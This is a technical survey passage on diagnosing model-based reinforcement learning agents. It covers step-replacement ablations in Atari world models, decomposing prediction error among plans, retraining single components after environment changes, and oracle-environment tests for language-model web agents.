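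## Repairing or damaging only part of a model's predictions

Replacing the whole transition model with a simulator can show that better predictions would help, but not which steps of a rollout or which parts of a predicted state need to improve. Dividing a planner's loss between prediction and distance has the same limitation, because it treats the model's predictions as a single component. To find out, researchers have corrected a few steps at a time, corrected part of the error in a predicted state, or added known errors to a perfect model.

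### Replacing a few imagined steps

In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang studied models that predict the screens of Atari games. They gave each model a real starting situation and 60 recorded actions, then compared the imagined game with the real one. A separate detector, trained once per game, used each pair of consecutive screens to detect whether the player had gained or lost points and whether the episode had ended. They computed the imagined return $\hat G$ from the detector's output, counting every reward as 1 or −1.

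They then replaced some of the imagined pairs with the real ones and ran the detector again. If $\hat G^m$ is the return after replacing the steps in the set $m$, and $G$ is the true return, the share of the error removed is

$$R(m) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\hat G^m - G|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\hat G - G|}$$

with both averages taken over 400 starting situations.

Suppose the player scores once, at step 40. With a discount of 0.99, the point is worth 0.68 at the start. If the model leaves it out, the imagined return is 0 and the error is 0.68. Replacing steps 39 to 41 removes the whole error. Liu and Tang's control replaced the same number of steps at random, and three random steps would have only a 5% chance of including step 40.

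"Swapping Components to Find Why Model-Based Agents Fail" tested 44 combinations of model and game, mostly with models from the published families DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus. Replacing the predictions at event steps, where a reward arrives or the episode ends, removed a median of 70% of the return error. These replacements included one step on either side of each event, because some games update the score display late. Replacing predictions at random steps removed 17%, and replacing event steps removed more error than replacing random steps in 39 of the 44 combinations.

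Replacing the steps with the largest visual errors did no better than replacing steps at random. It removed between 11% and 15% of the return error across three standard measures of visual error. The models' images of the event steps were about as accurate as their images of other steps, so checking the images for mistakes would have given no reason to pick the event steps.

Part of this result follows from how the return is calculated. Apart from the timing of the episode's end, an imagined return can be wrong only if the detector misses a real event or reports one that never happened. Replacing event steps corrects the missed events, and replacing all the other steps corrects the invented ones. The 70% therefore means that these models mostly miss events instead of inventing them. The table shows two typical cases and three exceptions:

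| Model and game | Steps in the event set | Error removed by replacing events | By replacing random steps | By replacing all other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Freeway | 4.6% | 68% | −4% | −6% |
| Simulus, Krull | 58.5% | 93% | 78% | −3% |
| Simulus, MsPacman | 42.1% | 33% | 36% | 65% |
| IRIS, Seaquest | 10.7% | −26% | 7% | 43% |
| DIAMOND, Boxing | 19.6% | 12% | 19% | 72% |

Krull shows why the random control is necessary. Its event set covers more than half the game, so replacing any equally large set of steps would have removed most of the 93%. Rewards are also frequent in MsPacman, but replacing events there helped IRIS and Simulus slightly less than replacing random steps, which suggests that their errors are spread through the whole game.

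A negative figure means that the replacement made the return less accurate, which can happen when errors cancel. If the model in the example above also predicts a point at step 10 that doesn't occur, worth 0.91, its return is too high by only 0.24. Restoring the missed point then raises the error to 0.91.

The Boxing result depends on the method used to measure rewards. According to the detector, DIAMOND's average imagined return was 6.67 when the true average was 2.31, which suggested that DIAMOND was adding false points. When Liu and Tang used DIAMOND's own reward predictor instead, most of the error came from real events.

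The detector had to identify rewards in real games with an F1 score of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But a detector that works on real screens may still make mistakes on imagined ones. In that case, replacing a pair of screens gives the detector more familiar input as well as correcting the model, so some of the 70% could be substitution-induced shift. Some evidence against this explanation is that events also beat random steps in all 25 combinations where the model's own reward predictor was reliable enough to use.

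### Missing events and how to restore them

A model might draw an event a few steps early or late instead of leaving it out. Liu and Tang tested this with their own model, which was trained to predict a single next screen by minimizing squared pixel error. In Freeway, the detector found 9% of the real rewards at the right step and only 15% within eight steps of it. Across five games, at least 76% of the shortfall remained with this tolerance, so most undetected events were missing altogether.

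They then trained a diffusion network, which generates screens by gradually removing noise, on the same data. Before running four of the five comparisons, they wrote down a prediction that the new network would reduce the return error if the old one caught fewer than half of the events, and would not otherwise. This was right all four times. In Seaquest, for example, the average error fell from 1.35 to 0.57. Training the diffusion network to make a single prediction, without random sampling, worked about as well, so the gain probably came from the network's design.

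*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) instead changes the training objective to give more weight to the regions of the screen that matter for the task. This improved closed-loop rollouts in three model architectures.

Correcting events also improved the choice of plans. Liu and Tang had models rank eight plans from each of 150 game states. In the seven combinations that passed their reliability checks, using real event steps reduced the median loss due to choosing the wrong plan from 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalized scale. However, they rated each plan from its recorded outcome and did not run an agent that replanned as it played.

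### Where a mistake starts

These replacements leave every other imagined screen unchanged. For example, the model might send the ball in the wrong direction at step 10, causing the paddle to miss it at step 40. Correcting step 40 would restore the return, but correcting step 10 would have no effect. The method therefore finds the steps where the return goes wrong, which may come long after the mistake that caused the problem.

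Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, let the later steps change. They took an agent that won at Pong with the maximum score of 21 and blacked out its view at 15 moments, which reduced the score to 15. The normal game served as the world model, and the game with blackouts served as reality. They could restore the normal game at chosen steps, let play continue from there and see whether the score recovered.

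Only two of the 15 blackouts mattered, at steps 536 and 1,311. The agent did not lose the first point until about step 600. To find the two steps, the method divides the game into blocks, drops those whose repair makes no difference and keeps halving the rest, using Shapley values to assign blame. It needed 156 simulated runs for games of 3,000 steps, while the same calculation without halving failed even with 5,000 runs.

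Li and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so they could check the results against them. Their guarantee assumes that the harmful steps are few and all push the score in the same direction. Two faults that cancel each other within a block could make the block look harmless.

### Errors shared by every plan

An error at a single step can also be divided. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min and colleagues studied goal-image planners and separated the error common to all candidate action sequences from the error that differs between them.

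For $K$ sequences, let $p_j$ be the predicted final state of sequence $j$ and $z_j$ the encoding of its real outcome, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar z$. The mean squared error then splits exactly in two:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|p_j - z_j\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\bar p - \bar z\|^2}_{\text{common}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|(p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z)\|^2}_{\text{action-specific}}$$

Suppose there are two plans, A and B, the goal is at (0, 0) and the cost is the squared distance to it. Plan A really ends at (1, 0) and plan B at (2, 0), so A is better. The model predicts (2, 3) for A and (1, 3) for B:

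| States used | Cost of A | Cost of B | Plan chosen | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 1 | 4 | A | 0 |
| Model's predictions | 13 | 10 | B | 10 |
| Common error corrected | 4 | 1 | B | 1 |
| Action-specific error corrected | 10 | 13 | A | 9 |

Correcting the common error removes 90% of the squared error but leaves the choice wrong, while correcting the action-specific error removes only the remaining 10% but fixes the choice.

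A common error is not always harmless, because a shift in the predicted states can change the costs by different amounts. If the model gets the difference between A and B exactly right but shifts both by (−4, 0), it predicts (−3, 0) and (−2, 0). The costs are 9 and 4, so the planner wrongly chooses B. In general, a common error $d = \bar p - \bar z$ changes the difference in cost between plans $i$ and $j$ by

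$$2\,\langle d,\; p_i - p_j\rangle$$

which is zero when the shift is at right angles to the difference between the two predictions. In the table, the common error of (0, 3) has no effect on the choice for this reason.

Min and colleagues tested four model designs on Push-T, Two-Room, the cube task and the arm-reaching task Reacher, with 256 starting points per task and 300 plans from each. The common error was the larger part of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting the action-specific error led to better decisions than correcting the common error, even though it left more squared error. The advantage appeared both in how well the costs ranked the plans and in the quality of the 30 lowest-cost plans. No combination showed a clear advantage for correcting the common error on either measure.

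In an earlier sample of 64 starting points, the rank correlation between a plan's cost and its real distance from the goal was 0.633 for DINO-WM on Reacher. Correcting the common error removed 92% of the squared error but raised the correlation only to 0.635. Correcting the other 8% raised it to 0.836.

The comparison does not show which error is easier to reduce by training, because correcting the common error requires only the true average outcome, while correcting the action-specific error requires true information about all 300 plans. The formula also does not explain which combinations will show the reversal. Min and colleagues measured the angle between the common error and the differences among plans, and found similar angles in the six combinations with the reversal and the other ten.

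### Scoring the predicted and the real outcome

They also tried replacing each predicted state completely with the encoding of the real outcome. This is close to the test that accompanied the known-solution method, but it uses 300 plans from each starting point, all from the last round of a LeWorldModel planner's search. The table gives the rank correlation between cost and real distance from the goal:

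| Task | LeWorldModel, predicted outcomes | LeWorldModel, real outcomes | Four other designs, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.56 |
| Two-Room | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 |

On the first three tasks, the encoded real outcomes contained much of the correct order of plans that the predictions missed. On the cube task, even the encoded real outcomes gave almost no information about which plans were better, so a more accurate transition model would not have improved the ranking. The correlation stayed near zero even at starting points where all 300 plans ended at different distances, so ties between plans do not explain this result.

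But the cost is still of some use on the cube task. When Gao and colleagues gave a planner of this type perfect predictions and kept its cost, success rose by more than 10 points. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu and colleagues also blamed the distance for at most 20% of decisions in any task, including this one. These results may conflict with those of Min and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Min and colleagues tested whether the cost could rank the plans that remained after the search had narrowed them down. A cost that fails at this might still work earlier in the search or pick out a single good plan.

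### Better predictions without clearly better behaviour

In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues selected the 30 best-scoring plans after each correction, averaged their actions and executed the result in the simulator. On Push-T and Reacher, correcting the common error gave better outcomes than correcting the action-specific error, the opposite of the main study's result. The averaging did not cause this, since the same tendency appeared when the 30 plans were executed one by one. The model, starting points and candidate plans all differed from those in the main study, and it is unclear which difference explains the reversal.

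The corrections so far all use real outcomes, which an agent does not have when it plans. To test whether training could make similar corrections, the researchers fine-tuned LeWorldModel 72 times with six training objectives. Some objectives reduced the action-specific error, but none of those tested in a full planner clearly raised its success rate over ordinary fine-tuning. On Reacher, one objective cut the relative action-specific error by 8.4%, while the success rate changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

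One reason for caution is that a model can lower its action-specific error without getting any better at telling actions apart. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences between plans relative to the real ones, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. The relative error is

$$Q = (1-c^2) + (g-c)^2$$

With $c = 0.5$, predicted differences of the right size give an error of 1.0. Halving their size lowers the error to 0.75 without correcting their direction. On Push-T, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the size of the predicted differences over 20 steps from 0.71 to 0.25 times the real size, but did not clearly improve their direction.

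Lu and colleagues looked for a measure of error that would predict better choices. The planner's choice stays the same if every predicted cost is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, so they measured only the error that remains after the best such adjustment. If the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and real-outcome costs at one starting point is positive, the remaining error is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

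Further training reduced the prediction error by 23% for both DINO-WM on Push-T and LeWorldModel on the cube task. The adjusted error fell by 19% on Push-T but only 3% on the cube task. On new Push-T test cases, training closed 57% of the gap between the original model's choices and those based on real outcomes, compared with 8% on new cube test cases. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the correlation with better choices was 0.82 for the adjusted error and 0.61 for the squared error.

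Averaging the rescaled costs from three separately trained copies of a model should partly cancel errors peculiar to one copy. With LeWorldModel on Push-T, success rose from 89.6% for a single copy to 92.0% with averaging. Giving a single copy three times as many candidate plans did not help. Over nine planned comparisons, however, the average gain in success from averaging costs was only 0.5 percentage points.

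### Adding errors of a known size

An experimenter can also damage a perfect model instead of repairing a learned one. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, did this in an 8×8 grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six state variables matter: the positions of the agent and key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. Six others, such as a colour and the positions of two moving distractions, have no effect.

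The model applied the true rules of the game and then added random noise, with separate settings for relevant and irrelevant variables. The planner searched every sequence of four moves, rounded the predicted positions to the nearest square and looked up the final state in an exact table of optimal values. Therefore, neither the search nor the value function could explain a difference between models.

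| Noise added | Total error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 97% |
| Irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant variables | 0.152 | 37% |

The perfect model has a small error because some of the distractions move at random. The two noisy models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 points in success.

The irrelevant noise was harmless by design, because the planner never uses those variables. Reducing the relevant noise from 0.35 to 0.20 squares raised success from 37% to 85%, but reducing it from 0.10 to zero gained nothing because rounding already removed the smaller errors. The benefit of a repair therefore depends on how much error remains as well as how much the repair removes.

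The experiment does not separate the effects of the six relevant variables. When noise was added only to these six, about 96% of their squared error came from the two yes-or-no variables for the key and the door. Errors in the agent's position may have caused much less of the damage.

The task also determines which variables are relevant. Wang and colleagues added noise to the colour, which made no difference in the original game. In a second game, where the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard, the same noise reduced the success rate from 97% to 82%.

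Changing a model's input can damage its predictions even when the change has no physical meaning. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) injected faults into the commands given to two models that predict what a moving robot will see. The most harmful fault added a full turn to an angle, which changed the number but not the commanded path. The test measured the quality of the predicted video and did not include a planner.

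In the grid, the experimenters knew exactly which variables mattered. When they estimated this from data instead, they gave about 40% of the weight to irrelevant variables, and the resulting error measure predicted success no better than total error did. Across the 48 models with added noise, relevant error had a correlation of −0.98 with success, compared with −0.32 for total error. But neither measure reliably ranked seven learned models.

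Two of their learned models had errors that such averages hide. One was trained on random movements that rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it predicted that the agent would still lack the key after picking it up. As a result, the door never opened in the planner's predictions, and the agent never reached the goal.

Another model was trained to predict only the relevant variables. It had the lowest relevant error of the seven models but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its longer predictions drifted into states unlike its training data. The size of an error therefore doesn't measure the benefit of repairing it, even when the error covers only the relevant variables. To find that benefit, an experimenter has to make the repair and run the planner.

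## Retraining one part after the environment changes

Wang and colleagues could add and remove errors because they had the exact rules of their grid. Nobody has exact rules for a slippery ramp, so experimenters can instead let a robot collect data on the ramp, retrain one component on that data while freezing the others, and see whether the robot's performance recovers.

Levy and colleagues tested a four-legged robot whose model had been trained in simulation. They covered the ramp with Teflon, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic, and retrained only the transition model, which needs no reward labels. They left the reward predictor frozen because they had no real reward labels, which are hard to get outside a simulator. On a run held out from training, the prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The retrained model predicted that the robot would slip, where the original had predicted firm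 footing, and the planner chose different movements. When the researchers also unfroze the value function, it lost much of what it had learned in simulation.

### Equal data and a shared encoder

To compare how much performance recovers after retraining different components, experimenters need to give each component the same data and the same number of updates. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) trains versions of TD-MPC2's transition model on 100,000 interactions each, collected in different ways, and freezes everything else. The amount of data therefore can't explain a difference between the versions. The same data may still be more informative for one component than for another. An episode of 1,000 steps with one reward at the end has 1,000 examples of a transition but only one of a reward.

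A shared encoder is a bigger problem, because updating it changes the inputs of every component. Suppose the encoder multiplies the agent's position by 1 to get the latent state, the reward predictor multiplies the latent state by 4, and the transition model adds 1 to it for each step to the right. At position 1 the predicted reward is 4. The real reward then drops to 1, and training corrects the prediction by lowering the encoder's multiplier to 0.25. A real step to the right now changes the latent state by 0.25, but the transition model still adds 1, so retraining meant for the reward predictor has made the transition model wrong.

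Freezing the encoder prevents this, but a partial separation may not. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced Dreamer 4, the reward predictor and policy can take the world model's internal signals as input, but the world model cannot take theirs. The reward loss can still change the weights they share. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses a reproduction of Dreamer 4 and lets the reward loss update the transition model for 30,000 steps. Its control trains for another 30,000 steps without rewards, which separates the effect of the reward loss from that of longer training.

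### Recovery patterns in a two-by-two test

In the game with the coloured rooms, going left from the hall leads to a green room worth 10 points and going right leads to a blue room worth 4. If the two rewards swap, the agent should go right. It should also go right if the doors swap instead, so that left leads to the blue room. In both cases the agent at first goes left and gets 4 points, so we can't tell from its behaviour which change took place.

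An experimenter collects new data through both doors and retrains one component. The planner looks two moves ahead, far enough to reach the reward. The result depends on what the component trains to predict:

| Component retrained | Training target | After the rewards swap | After the doors swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Reward in the real room | Recovers | Fails |
| Reward predictor | Real reward, given the predicted room | Recovers | Recovers |
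| Transition model | The real next room | Fails | Recovers |
| Transition model | A room that the frozen reward predictor scores correctly | Recovers | Recovers |

The change is identified correctly in the first and third rows. The second row uses Talvitie's method of training the reward predictor on the model's own predictions. After the doors swap, the reward predictor learns to give 4 points to the green room, which the model wrongly predicts on the left. In the last row, the transition model trains only through the reward error, which is one part of MuZero's training. After the rewards swap, it learns to predict the blue room on the left, although the door still leads to the green one. After either swap, retraining either the faulty component or the sound one restores the right choice, so recovery doesn't show which one was at fault.

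The agent's failure to recover after retraining can also mislead. If the planner looks only one move ahead, it relies on the value function, which still gives the green room 10 points. Retraining the reward predictor then has no effect, even though the rewards are what changed. And if the new data comes only from the left door, the retrained transition model correctly predicts that the left door leads to the blue room but still predicts that the right door does too, so the agent has no reason to switch.

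Psychologists have run a similar test on people. In a task described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and finally choose between the two first pictures. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people have difficulty when the transitions change. One explanation is that they store the discounted number of future visits to each state under their current policy, a matrix $M$. *Reward Bases* gives the resulting values as

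$$V = Mr$$

where $r$ lists the reward in each state. A new $r$ gives new values at once, but a change in the transitions makes $M$ itself wrong. A learner of this kind has no separate transition model to retrain, because $M$ combines the transitions with the policy.

### Changing one reward far away

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents can use news about one place to change their behaviour everywhere else. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. An experiment has three phases:

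1. The agent trains everywhere, with 4 points for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent starts close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it sees nothing else.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, with the new rewards.

On the 25×4 grid, with a discount of 0.97, doubling a reward makes up for about 23 extra steps. The best policy therefore leads to T1 from almost everywhere in the first phase and to T2 in the third. An agent with a good model and planner should switch from T1 to T2 during the second phase, without revisiting the rest of the grid.

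The researchers paused training at regular intervals in the third phase and measured the fraction $f_i$ of test episodes that reached T2 in time. Their measure, the LoCA regret (for Local Change Adaptation), is

$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. A regret of 1,000 is equivalent to failing every test for 1,000 steps and then passing them all.

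| Agent on the grid | LoCA regret |
|---|---|
| One-step model, full replanning at every step | 0 |
| One-step model, one value update per step | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ), a model-free method | 14,920 |
| Two-step model, one value update per step | 24,870 |
| Five-step model, one value update per step | 34,770 |
| Q-learning | 39,520 |

The rows for longer models come from a separate run in which the one-step model scored 1,680. The longer models predict where the agent will be several moves later if it follows its usual policy. That policy headed for T1, so the predictions are out of date once the agent should go elsewhere.

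Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car with a second end state at the bottom of the hill. Its best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Doubling the search to 100 simulations per move made little difference. The researchers suspected MuZero's model and values depended too much on its usual policy, but said more experiments were needed. They also tried PlaNet, which plans at decision time in a learned latent model, but it never learned the task well enough to be scored.

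### Four causes of failure

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They measured the average return from starting points across the whole environment, without waiting for the second phase to end, and classed an agent as adaptive if its return was close to the best possible in both of the first two phases.

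Wan and colleagues began with three small agents that learned equally well in the first phase. Only one adapted to the new reward. It used a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states. The second agent differed from it only in updating the value of its current state, so the new reward never affected the values of distant states. The third differed from the first only in using a two-step model. Each comparison changed one design choice, so these two causes of failure are well supported for the small agents. Wan and colleagues believe the first cause partly explains MuZero's result, but they did not test that by changing MuZero.

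Tests of PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, revealed the other two causes. Both agents had to use images to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets, and neither adapted. Maps of DreamerV2's predicted rewards showed that when its memory kept all its old experience, the outdated rewards interfered and the prediction for T1 stayed too high. When the experimenters cleared the memory at the start of the phase, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the agent forgot the rewards everywhere else.

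The first two causes lie in how the agent updates its values and in what its model predicts, and the last two lie in the training data, even though the reward predictor would be the obvious place to look when only a reward had changed. Wan and colleagues also repaired a simple linear Dyna agent by changing only the states from which it planned, replacing artificial states with ones it had recently visited. A version with neural networks still failed, even with the best settings they found.

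### Forgetting only what is out of date

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which past experience the agent deletes. An ordinary replay buffer, which stores past experience, drops its oldest entry when full, whereas this one drops the oldest entry in the neighbourhood of the new one. A small network identifies the neighbours. It is trained at the start to place states close together if one action connects them.

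With this buffer, a Dyna agent with neural networks, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all adapted. DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted about 2.5 points for T1, more than the 2 available at T2, so its predictions still favoured T1, the wrong target. With the new buffer, it predicted about 1. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 entries, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one. Because the networks and planning methods stayed the same, the results strongly suggest that the training data caused these failures. But the experiments changed only rewards, and the researchers note that changed transitions could alter which states are neighbours.

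Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came closer to retraining a single part. Their model has a separate reward predictor for each region. When the agent detects a change, it deletes the old data for that region, freezes the encoder and the rest of the model, and retrains that region's reward predictor. The value function or policy keeps learning from the model's predictions. These agents adapted much faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer.

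One of their tests also made the area around T1 slippery, with a 20% chance of slipping. The agents' results followed a similar pattern, even though the version with separate reward predictors never updated its transition model after the change. This is probably because the best policy now avoids T1 from most places, so the transition model's errors near T1 rarely matter. Recovery after retraining the reward predictor therefore does not show that the transition model was still correct.

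### Carrying weights over to a new task

*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) examines which learned components help when an agent first receives a task reward. A MuZero agent explored without a task, earning a bonus for unfamiliar observations. It then trained on tasks, starting with some of its old weights and resetting the others. Every component continued to learn, so the experiment tests which weights make a good starting point.

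The main test was Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, with 150 million steps of exploration followed by 1 million with rewards. For comparison, they used the Q-learning agent that Anand and colleagues had built to match MuZero:

| Exploration | Training on the task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 9.3 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.9 |
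| None | MuZero | 8.5 |

The interaction is $12.7 - 5.0 - 9.3 + 6.9 = 5.3$. MuZero's exploration helped only if MuZero also learned the task, perhaps because Q-learning could not use the transition model's weights.

Walker and colleagues then carried over fewer and fewer components. Resetting the parts that predict rewards, values and actions from imagined states lowered performance slightly, and resetting the transition model lowered it further. The model therefore contributed something beyond the encoder, policy prior and value function. Resetting the policy prior also hurt performance, but resetting the reward and value predictions for the current observation made no visible difference. Those predictions concerned the exploration bonus, so they may have been irrelevant to the game. Walker and colleagues reset the components in only one order, so the results don't show how much the transition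 model would help without the old policy prior.

On RoboDesk, where the objects were the same as in exploration, the old weights sped up learning but did not improve the final result. On Meta-World, where the objects were new, the old weights gave a small advantage for about the first 20 million frames, and the choice of which components to keep made little difference.

### Recent single-part repairs

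Few studies from 2025 and 2026 retrain the parts of a world-model agent separately after the environment changes, and most of those retrain only the transition model. None of the studies discussed here compares retraining only the transition model, only the reward model and only the value function in the same agent.

Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, changed only the physics of four simulated tasks, for example by adding wind or reversing the controls. They froze the whole world model and trained a small network to correct its predicted transitions, using 40,000 steps from the altered task. The policy then learned inside the corrected model, using the old reward predictor. This agent kept its high scores through 3 million updates. Agents that retrained the original transition model sometimes improved at first, but all eventually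 overfitted the small dataset, and agents that retrained everything did so sooner. Retraining the transition model directly did not produce a lasting recovery, even though the experimenters knew the transitions were at fault, so a failed repair can mean that the method had too little data.

Two later methods also correct the predictions of a latent model. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) learns corrections over three episodes while keeping the encoder and the cross-entropy planner fixed. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) studies planners that must adapt to changed transitions without observing rewards.

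### When a retrained part makes up for another's error

Retraining can work even if it leaves the fault in place. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that a planner with a wrong model can still follow the optimal policy if training adjusts only its costs for each step and for the final state. These costs do the work of a reward predictor and a value function. For one step of lookahead, the adjusted reward is

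$$\tilde r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma V(\hat s')$$

where $Q^*$ is the true value of the action and $\hat s'$ is the wrongly predicted next state. Adding $\gamma V(\hat s')$ back gives exactly $Q^*$, whatever the model predicts.

After the doors swap, going left is worth 3.6 and going right is worth 9, but the old model scores them at 9 and 3.6. An invented penalty of 5.4 for going left and an invented bonus of 5.4 for going right correct both scores. The agent recovers completely, even though its transition model is still wrong about both doors.

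Practical repairs can also work by changing a part that isn't at fault. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) leaves a pretrained world model untouched and adapts only its interfaces. This recovers most of the improvement from AdaJEPA, an earlier adaptation method, while updating 97–99% fewer parameters, and it does particularly well when the transitions have changed. In supervised learning, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best layers to retrain depend on the type of change, with the first few working best for corrupted images. The best place for a repair is therefore only weak evidence of where the fault is.

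Checking the retrained component against its own target is more reliable. No move in the hall actually adds or subtracts 5.4 points, so the reward predictor has become less accurate even though the agent plays better. This affects behaviour if the environment changes again. If the green room's reward falls to zero and the agent updates that room's value, the agent with the invented rewards scores left at −5.4 and right at 9, so it goes right into the green room and gets nothing. An agent with a corrected transition model goes left and gets the 4 points in the blue room.

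## Language-model agents given the real outcomes of their actions

Websites, office programs and board games are software, so an experimenter can often copy the whole environment, which is impossible with a physical object like a slippery ramp. The experimenter can then try an action in the copy and show the agent what really happened. This is especially useful for agents built on large language models, because many of those models are proprietary and outsiders cannot retrain one part of them.

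*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced an early agent of this kind, WebDreamer, which uses a language model to imagine the results of its actions on the web. Suppose a user asks such an agent to cancel an order in an online shop. The agent proposes three actions: clicking "Cancel", clicking "Return" and opening the order's details. It writes a short description of the page that each would lead to, scores the descriptions and carries out the action with the best score. Its parts correspond roughly to those of the earlier agents:

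| Part | What it does | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Suggests candidate actions | Policy prior |
| Predictor | Writes out what each action would do | Transition model |
| Judge | Scores the predicted outcomes | Reward predictor and value function |
| Decision to consult | Chooses whether to predict before acting | Part of the search procedure |

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, write the choice as

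$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a_i} V\big(I,\, o,\, a_i,\, \phi(o, a_i, I)\big)$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $o$ the current page, $a_i$ a candidate action, $\phi$ the predictor and $V$ the judge.

An oracle-environment ablation replaces the output of $\phi$ with the real outcomes. The experimenter saves the state of the shop, executes the first candidate in the copy, records the resulting page, restores the saved state and repeats this for the other candidates. The judge then scores the real pages. If the agent now makes the right choice, wrong predictions explain the original mistake. If it still fails and one of the candidates would have worked, the cause is a scoring failure by the judge. If none of them would have worked, the cause is a search failure by the proposer.

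### Conditions for a fair test

The resets have to be exact. If one candidate deletes a file and the experimenter does not restore it, the next candidate cannot read it. When the outcome also depends on a database, a login or a clock, the experimenter has to restore that as well as the visible page.

Both versions of the agent need the same number of candidates, turns and tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). They should also have the same judge, with the same instructions. An agent that compares ten real outcomes may beat one that compares three predicted ones only because it has more options. Real web pages also use many tokens. Chae and colleagues found that a simplified page averaged about 4,000.

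The copy must not reveal whether an attempt passes the benchmark's success check. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of independent attempts. If it makes 16 attempts in copies and uses that check to pick a successful one, it will succeed $1 - 0.7^{16} = 99.7\%$ of the time. Picking an attempt at random would succeed 30% of the time, so the whole gain comes from the check.

Hidden information can also leak, as with the ghost timers. In a household game where the agent has to find a mug, it can open a drawer in the copy and see what is inside without using a move. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, used a narrower oracle in a science game. It reported only whether an action was valid, so the agent could not use it to search the rooms. They argue that agents also need to know what they are currently unsure of, which simulated outcomes show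 only indirectly. An oracle that reveals hidden objects would make this need hard to detect.

### Choosing between real outcomes

Chae and colleagues came close to a clean test of whether seeing the real outcomes of actions helps language models choose between them. They took 100 instructions from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and recorded one action that a person took while carrying out each. They mixed that action with nine wrong ones and asked four language models to find it. Without seeing the pages that the actions led to, the models were right 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o was right 53% of the time without the pages and 73% with them.

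The proposer did not cause any of the remaining errors, because the right action was always on the list. The judge may have misread the pages, or the outcome of a single step may not have shown which action led toward the goal. Some of the actions counted as wrong may also have been reasonable.

With 100 cases, the 20-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The gain measures the benefit of real outcomes over no outcomes. An ablation of the full agent would compare real outcomes with predicted ones, and could show a smaller gain if the predictions already helped. They probably would not have helped much here, because in a separate test the four models picked the true next page from two similar options only 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

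### Testing the predictor and the judge separately

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on state prediction and reward estimation before building an agent for websites and desktop programs. In the next-state test, a model chose between the true next state and a similar one. In the progress test, it chose between three states from a successful run and three from a failed one. In the planning test, it wrote a complete plan, which another language model checked against a tutorial.

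| Model | Next state | Progress | Plan, no tutorial | Plan, with tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77.0% | 83.7% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.0% | 85.7% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0% | 86.7% | 65% | 95% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that the models understand single steps and recognize progress well but cannot predict long procedures reliably. The planning test is weak evidence about prediction, though, because writing a plan also depends on the proposer. The test covered only 40 samples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the plans, including its own.

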